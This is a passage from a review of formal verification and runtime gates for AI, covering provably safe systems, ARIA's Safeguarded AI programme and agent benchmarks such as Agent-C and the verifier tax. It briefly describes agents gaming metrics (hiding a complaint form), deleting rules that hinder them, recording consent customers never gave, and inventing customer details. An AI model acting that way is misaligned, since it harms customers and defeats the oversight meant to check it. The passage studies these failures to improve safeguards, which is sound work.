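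*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) made a model of GPT-2's size easier to verify by simplifying its attention and activation functions, removing its normalization steps and replacing selected attention heads with short programs. The part of the rebuilt model that chooses which kind of quotation mark closes a quotation has just three connections. A solver proved that it chooses correctly on 1,280 fixed prompts, which running it on those prompts could also have shown. The solver also proved that sufficiently small changes to the model's final internal state never alter the choice, which no finite number of runs can show. Somani found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts.

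The method didn't work even on the very similar task of choosing the right closing bracket. The model only has to track which bracket opened the passage, just as it does with quotation marks. But when Somani tried to isolate the part of the model that does this, the result was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

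## Guarantees about effects on the physical and social world

A proof about a neural network relates its inputs to its outputs. People usually care more about what happens next, such as whether a robot hits someone. To prove anything about that, engineers need a mathematical description of the surroundings as well as the software.

### The case for provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers and dangerous machines take only actions that come with a proof of safety. Processors would run only proof-carrying code. Drones, laboratory equipment and other devices would operate under "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a formal rule before the device acts. Meta-contracts would govern changes to those rules, for example by requiring a vote.

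In one scenario, terrorists use artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under the proposal, the design software would need a proof that the product is safe for humans, and the DNA synthesizer and drones would each need one before they started. Any one of these checks could stop the attack. As with proofs about software, nobody would have to trust the AI that supplied the proofs.

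Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code. In a toy example Tegmark describes in *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers, and his team proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. Doing this for a language model is far harder. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, by which time it might be too late.

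Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in everything the axioms describe. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, a safety property without a proof must be violable, and a powerful AGI may find out how. This is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, because one could in principle list all its reachable states. But the list may be too long for any computer, so a system can be safe even if nobody is able to find a proof. The argument also covers only what the description includes. If a drone's description leaves out gusts of wind, a proof that it can't crash doesn't apply on a windy day.

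### World model, specification and verifier

Both men later joined a larger group that developed a general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Each part can be weak or strong:

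| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Specification | Ordinary text that an AI interprets | Handwritten formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

Suppose a language model directs a robot arm that loads shelves in a marked zone of a warehouse. People sometimes walk into the zone, and the arm must never be there at the same time. The world model has three assumptions:

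    a person moves at most 2 m/s
    the sensor detects anyone within 2.4 m of the zone,
        and the software reacts within 0.2 s
    once ordered out, the arm is outside the zone within 1.0 s
        and stays outside until the software lets it in

The specification is a single line:

    always not (person_in_zone and arm_in_zone)

The arm starts outside the zone. A gate lets it in only while the sensor detects nobody, and commands it to leave as soon as someone appears. When a person moving at 2 m/s or less steps into the zone, they have taken at least 1.2 seconds to cover the last 2.4 metres. The software therefore commanded the arm to leave at least 1.0 second earlier, and the arm has left. If the person was already nearby when the system started, the gate never let the arm in. The proof holds whatever commands the language model sends to the arm.

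The world model allows every path a person could take at up to 2 m/s, including sudden turns, and the proof covers them all, so it doesn't depend on predicting what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because a model that predicted people accurately would be too complex to inspect.

The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose the sensor misses at most one approaching person in a million, and people approach 100 times a day. The probability of a violation in a year is then at most 3.65%, even if the misses tend to occur together.

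### How well a model can match the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used PropCheck, a verification tool, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It guaranteed against errors in the program, but not against a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80%. Dickson adds that, despite large investments, no one has proved that self-driving cars won't crash, because the cars' models of the world are only approximations.

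The robot arm has the same weakness. Someone running at 4 m/s covers the last 2.4 metres in 0.6 seconds, and the arm may still be in the zone when they arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend conservative over-approximation, meaning the world model should allow for more than will really happen. If it allows for people moving at 10 m/s, the proof covers nearly everyone, but the arm must then stay out whenever somebody is within 12 metres, so it would hardly ever operate in a busy warehouse.

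They also propose including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the world model becomes wrong with probability at most ε. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

    (1 − ε)ⁿ

An arm that makes ten decisions per second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the shift is only 75%. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee is 99.97%, but somebody has to justify that value of ε. Confirming it by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion steps without a modelling error, or nine and a half years of continuous operation.

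Another safeguard is to check the assumptions during operation and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. For the arm, the backup can be an emergency withdrawal. A moving car can't just turn off its controller, so it needs a trustworthy second controller that brings it to a safe stop. But the monitor must detect the problem early enough. A person moving at 3 m/s crosses the 2.4 metres in 0.8 seconds, while the arm may need 1.2 seconds to react and leave. A sensor with a range of 5 metres would give the arm about 1.7 seconds, but it wouldn't help if someone walked slowly and then sprinted the last metre.

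Critics and supporters also disagree about physics. Ben Goertzel, as quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warned that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro replies that known physics explains everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers should design machines so that they can be verified. Another participant objects that nobody could use those basic laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes. Engineers instead use measurements, approximations for particular materials, and generous safety margins. This is a more serious difficulty than undiscovered physics. A warehouse would measure how fast its arm withdraws, and the proof would depend on that measurement.

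Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down. This makes a wrong assumption easier to find but doesn't make the assumptions true. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. However, a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous plan needs to work only once and requires understanding only the part of the world it involves.

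### Stating what counts as harm

The arm's specification is short because the harm can be defined as two bodies being in the same place. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalize, since the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Requiring an AI never to give advice it believes is harmful would avoid this problem, but would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm can fail when an AI optimizes for it. For example, a shop's agent told to minimize complaints could make the complaint form hard to find.

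Even harm to other software can be hard to specify. One participant in the discussion with Omohundro considers it feasible to prove that a program resists attacks, but no known technique can prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of every system the program might reach. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour also faces theoretical limits, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out guarantees for narrow ones.

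Supporters therefore recommend starting with narrow requirements, such as that nobody can log into a computer without credentials, or that an AI chip works only in a permitted location. Specifying the behaviour of a whole machine instead of its parts can also help. For example, engineers can state that a car must not touch a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly which images show one.

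### Proofs about moving machines

Finding the proof is the least disputed step, since language models have made proofs much cheaper, and Dickson also expects AI to help here. But positions and speeds vary continuously, so a checker cannot list all the states. Engineers often use a barrier function instead. It is zero or negative at the start and positive in every forbidden state, and the controller must never let it become positive. For an arm moving towards a zone that is currently closed to it, one such function is

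    B(d, v) = v² / (2b) − d

Here d is the distance to the zone, v is the arm's speed towards it, and b is the deceleration the brakes can always provide. The first term is the braking distance, so B is at most zero as long as the arm can still stop in time. While the arm brakes, the braking distance and the remaining distance shrink by the same amount, so B doesn't rise. So a controller that starts braking before B becomes positive keeps the arm out of the zone. An arm moving at 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, must start braking at least 0.25 metres from the zone, plus the distance it covers while the software reacts.

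Such a function is too hard to write by hand for a complicated machine, so a neural network can learn a candidate, which a verifier then checks. The verifier has to bound the network's output for every state in a range, so the network must be small or simple enough for existing methods to handle.

### Matching the machine to the proof

A buyer of a DNA synthesizer might receive a valid proof that it can't make a certain pathogen. Dickson asks how the buyer could know that the proof describes this particular machine, which might have a hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. A full inspection might require taking the machine apart and learning its maker's secrets. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections.

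Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, but proving that such sensors catch every possible attack remains an open problem. An attacker could also trigger the erasure on purpose to disable the machine.

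Ordinary wear and equipment changes can also make a proof stop applying. If dust shortens the sensor's range or a heavier gripper slows the arm's withdrawal to 1.4 seconds, the warehouse's theorem is still correct, but its assumptions no longer hold. Maintenance staff can tell from the three assumptions what they have to measure.

### Biology and persuasion

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would verify that any given DNA sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit. Such verification requires a model of how molecular structures cause disease, which nobody has. Dickson notes that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 simulated minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to a thousand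 years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter on Dickson's post calls this a straw man, because the proposal also includes synthesizers that only refuse certain known pathogens. That version is realistic, since the synthesizer can compare each order with a list and the proof can cover the comparison. But the proof doesn't show that sequences missing from the list, such as those of a new virus, are harmless.

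Over-approximation doesn't solve this. Worst-case assumptions about people worked in the warehouse because a limit on their speed still left the arm some safe actions. Nobody knows a comparable limit on the damage an unfamiliar sequence might do, so a verifier using worst-case assumptions would have to reject nearly everything new, including useful medicines.

Guarantees about persuasion face a similar problem. Dickson points out that an AI's answer could end up in a speech or on social media, and that even a genuine photo can mislead people when it appears out of context. If the world model allows readers to do anything after reading a message, any message might lead to harm, so an agent would pass verification only if it sent none. A shop can prove that its agent never writes "only two left" unless the stock database shows two items, but it has no model it could use to prove that the message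 won't push a customer into a purchase they can't afford.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. The programme's original aim was to show that powerful AI could do useful work behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped that showing this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

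Nine teams began working on applications in 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, where a lack of safety guarantees had kept operators from adopting learning agents. The other planned to use the model checker PRISM to analyse automated business processes. Another team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the supply chains' processes.

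Then AI advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized AI for the programme because he expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The money instead went into tools that any model can use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped the next funding round for physical applications, though existing projects could finish. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to general chat access, but companies had already made powerful models widely available.

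Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and puts cybersecurity first. The plan builds on HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Such software protects the helicopter's computers from hackers, but its verification doesn't show that the flight path is safe.

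According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the programme offered £20 million for verified security software in 2026. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build. The call closed on 1 July, though ARIA accepts further applications on a rolling basis. It plans to announce the successful teams in the months after the call. In August, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 projects on the underlying theory as active and seven as closed. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's accounts of the programme describe models, tools and plans, but not yet a deployed physical system with a quantitative guarantee.

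Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe software much more exactly than a power grid or a hospital. Starting there also means that the programme will test modelling of the outside world, the most disputed part of the 2024 framework, later and on a smaller scale than ARIA first intended.

### Robots, vehicles and learned world models

For physical machines, Ammann's plan describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee about their combined behavior. The main controller could include an unverified language model. In the self-driving car that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, language models might ask passengers what they want and explain the car's decisions. Monitors check that traffic and weather stay within the conditions the world model covers. Outside those conditions, the backup enforces a smaller set of core rules.

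Tests of language models that control robots have produced weaker evidence than this design requires. AgentSpec and ProbGuard reduced dangerous actions by household robots, but only in simulation. A simulator can report exactly whether the stove is on, but a real robot has to work it out from camera images, and a correct rule about stoves won't help if the robot gets this wrong.

Handwritten world models are also impractical for places that keep changing, so some researchers want machines to learn them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 163 works and warned that accurate predictions don't make a learned model safe. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 routes, and its model is right about all but one, a dangerous route that it rates as safe and the fastest. The model is 99.9% accurate, but the robot takes the dangerous route every time. Some learned models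 also keep only the information that helps with the task, so they may leave out a hidden obstacle that has never affected the robot's reward.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes learning a world model that a verifier can analyse and estimating how far it may differ from reality. If the chance of a collision on a trip is 0.1% in the model, and the model's error is at most 0.5 percentage points, the real chance is at most 0.6%. When a robot enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a program for PRISM or a similar tool. The verifier would return any counterexamples, and the robot would try small tasks and collect more data.

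Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments with the complete system. The proposal lets the language model revise the specification, for example when a blocked corridor makes the original impossible to meet. An agent that can revise its specification might also delete a rule that hinders it, so people would have to prevent it from changing the rule against collisions.

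The error estimate is hardest to trust where the robot has little experience. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned to use a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it, so the robot keeps using the longer corridor.

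## From safe actions to tasks completed safely

A delivery robot that must not take an uncertified shortcut can still use the longer corridor. When a gate blocks a shop agent's refund call, the agent may not find another way to finish, and the customer leaves without a refund. A shop therefore needs to know how often its agent finishes the job without breaking a rule. The safe success rate measures this:

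    safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

### A hundred refund tasks

Suppose an agent without a gate handles 100 tasks. It breaks a rule in 80 of them, usually by skipping the identity check, but the right refund still reaches the right customer in 60 of those 80. It breaks no rule in the other 20 and completes 11 of them.

The shop then adds a gate, which blocks the forbidden call in 75 of the 80 tasks. The agent finds a permitted way to finish 9 of these and gets stuck on the other 66. It also completes the 5 tasks where the gate misses the violation. The gate changes nothing in the other 20 tasks.

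| | No gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a violation | 11 | 20 |
| Completed with a violation | 60 | 5 |
| Not completed | 29 | 75 |

The gate prevents 94% of the violations, but the agent safely completes only one task in five. That is nearly double the rate without the gate, although ordinary success falls from 71% to 25%. Judged by ordinary success alone, the gate would look harmful.

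In tasks where the agent should refuse, such as 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, blocking the call may be enough to succeed.

### The verifier tax study

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured safe success on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Over 2,970 runs with two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, they compared a plain agent with two versions that add a planning step and a verifier. The verifier is the same language model with a different prompt, so it offers no formal guarantee. In one version it checks calls for general correctness, and in the other its prompt also lists the company's rules. When it rejects a call, it gives a reason, and the agent may revise the call. After three rejections in a row, the software accepts the last attempt, but this happened in only 28 runs.

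A program then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing a record before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without explicit approval, and using details the agent had made up.

| Model and tasks | Completed: plain agent | Completed: verifier with rules | Safe success: plain agent | Safe success: verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
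| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden calls, with the highest rate in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. But safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, agent and task set, and reached 5.3% in the other. The agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the "verifier tax", while Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safely completed tasks.

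Tasks failed for two general reasons. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, the agent relied on customer or order details that nobody had given it, which made the run count as unsafe even if it ended correctly. Agents also coped badly when their actions were rejected, finding no permitted alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. Raising the limit from 15 turns to 80 still left safe success on retail tasks near zero.

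But blocking can't be the main cause, because the models were already bad at the tasks. Safe success was near zero even for the plain agent, which had no verifier. Runs without any rejection or tool error succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with rejections alone. The 94.1% interception rate also evidently leaves out most of the violations that the program later found in the logs. The verifier was instructed to approve any tool that only looks up data, so invented details in a lookup got through.

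### How much depends on the model and the feedback

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested other models on the same retail tasks. Its "utility" score counts a task only if the agent completes it and follows the policy, so it is a safe success rate. Without a gate, the score was 11.3% for Qwen3-8B, 25.5% for Qwen3-32B, 71.0% for GPT-5 and 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies audit violations differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, scores within this one study ranged from 11% to 77% depending on the model, so a result below 5% is weak evidence about agents built on stronger models.

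The effect of feedback is harder to isolate. On airline tasks that require a change, Kang and colleagues found that ToolGuard, which returns fixed error messages, lengthened conversations by 3.9 to 5.8 turns, while PolicyGuard, which gives specific advice, lengthened them by 1.7 to 3.8. But PolicyGuard also wrongly blocks fewer actions, so the better advice may explain only part of the difference. With LeanGuard, hints alone added two percentage points. In the study by Sah and colleagues, the verifier also explained its rejections, but the agents still rarely recovered. Advice seems to help mainly when the model is good enough to use it.

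### Agent-C

Agent-C, the system built by Kamath and colleagues, checks a call while the model is still producing it. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to write a different one. A developer might state that the agent may read an order only after looking up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules into logic. For each proposed call, it asks the SMT solver Z3 whether some continuation of the run makes all of this true together:

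    trace so far  and  proposed call  and  specification

Suppose the agent proposes a refund before any identity check. The rule requires the check to come first, and the earlier events in the trace can't be changed. No continuation can satisfy the rule, so Agent-C discards the call. If the model then calls the identity check, a compliant continuation exists, and the software carries out the call. Agent-C also discards a call if Z3 reaches no answer within two minutes.

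With open-weight models, Agent-C checks the type of each argument as soon as the model has written it and runs Z3 when the call is complete. After a failure, it rolls the text back to the tool's name and applies a penalty to make the model less likely to repeat the call. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expose the token probabilities that this method requires, so with GPT-5 and Claude, Agent-C discards the whole call and asks for another. If the model keeps failing, it receives an error message.

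Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never allows a call that would make it impossible to comply with the rules. This guarantee is enough for rules about earlier steps. But when a rule requires a later step, such as closing a file after opening it, the agent may still stop before taking that step, in which case Agent-C marks the run as ending in error.

With Agent-C, GPT-5's conformance to the policy rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success, measured as utility, rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conformance figures include 34 tasks in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. On ordinary tasks, safe success changed as follows:

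| Model and tasks | No gate | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 12.0% | 39.3% |

The small model gained far more than GPT-5, partly because it had broken the policy much more often. AgentSpec, which the team set up to reject forbidden calls without rewriting them, brought Qwen3-8B to only 29.4% on retail tasks. AgentSpec also let some violations through, so redirection alone doesn't explain the gap with Agent-C. A cleaner comparison keeps Agent-C's rules and changes only how the model retries. Rolling back to the tool's name gave 42.1%, and asking for a whole new call gave 36.5%.

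The 100% follows from the design and applies only to the formal rules. Consent is a particular weakness because the agent itself records a customer's approval by calling a special tool. If it records an approval that the customer never gave, Agent-C accepts the next step. LeanGuard's design avoids this with a separate confirmation screen. Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

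### Violations that no tool flags

Blocking alone can raise success when the forbidden action would have spoiled the result. *Reason Less, Verify More*, a July 2026 study, tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where most failures produce no error message. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking and reports success, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. The researchers wrote four gates, each a short program that reads the database before a change and applies one rule. The cancellation gate checks the fare, the booking time, any insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

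With the gates, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Of the 31 additional successful runs, 25 came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. In one task, a customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so in at most one of 16.

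GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers ran that test only once, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

The gates varied in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success, but removing any other gate raised it. Developers can find gates that block legitimate calls by replaying each gate over successful runs, as NOMOS does.

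Blocking a call also doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. If one of these gates crashes, the software lets the call through, so the guarantee holds only while the gate works.

On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, a similar gate did not help. The success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, though a bug in the gate also blocked some corrected calls.

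### How certain the evidence is

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues covers 38 studies and rates the evidence for nine principal claims. It uses GRADE, a scheme from medicine that rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each claim starts at high and drops one level for each of four problems: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. If the rating is very low, the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one, though the claim may still be true.

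Seven claims were rated very low certainty, including the verifier tax and the 100% conformance of systems such as Agent-C. Most of them rest on a single study. The seven also include the Planetarium translation scores, which newer models have far surpassed. The two claims with moderate certainty are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that models write well-formed temporal formulas more than 90% of the time. Neither is about whether enforcement works. GRADE normally starts observational studies at low certainty, and by that stricter standard, even these two would drop a level.

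The review's summary of the verifier tax also needs correcting. It rates the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, but in the original results the agent with the rule-based verifier had a safe success rate equal to or slightly above the plain agent's. In a separate benchmark the review cites, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. That benchmark had no gate to block actions, so it supports the distinction between success and safe success but can't show that blocking causes the gap.

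One person originally screened the studies. In September 2026, three of the review's authors, including that person, checked 37 records from a repeated search and agreed unanimously on 32. All three accepted 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, among them AgentGuard and PAT-Agent, and rejected three that it had included. Nobody reread the full texts or repeated the data extraction, and at least one error from those steps remains. The review states that no included study reports the effect on a whole task's duration, but Kamath and colleagues do report it. The main search ended in May 2026, before the July gate study appeared.

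### Measuring the results together

A safe success rate depends on which rules the evaluators count. If they leave out the hardest rules, the rate goes up without any change in the agent's behaviour. Dantas and colleagues therefore propose reporting it together with coverage, the share of the required rules that the system can express, and with the delay it adds. Suppose a shop compares three gates and scores all of them against its full policy:

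| | Gate A | Gate B | Gate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| Added delay per task | 0.1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| Safe success | 85% | 80% | 75% |

Gate C is worse than Gate B in every respect, so the shop can drop Gate C. To choose between the other two, the shop sets a minimum coverage and a maximum delay, then takes the gate with the highest safe success among those that meet both limits. If it requires 80% coverage and accepts a five-second delay, it should choose Gate B. None of the 38 studies reports all three measures consistently enough to apply this method.

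The shop should also measure safe success under attack, because results on ordinary tasks can be misleading. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial tasks Kamath and colleagues wrote. Those attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can study the gate and adapt.

Evaluations should count wrongful blocks separately to show whether a gate or the agent caused a failure. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures them for guards that react when data changes between the agent's decision and its action. It uses paired scenarios to distinguish changes that invalidate the action from changes that don't.

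All of these measures require a reliable test of whether the agent completed the task. *Veritas* (2026) tested τ²-bench's checker on correct runs, runs in which the agent did nothing, and runs that were slightly wrong. The checker judged every run correctly on only 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one slightly wrong run. On some tasks, it also couldn't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing, so a gate that blocks every call would get a perfect score on them.
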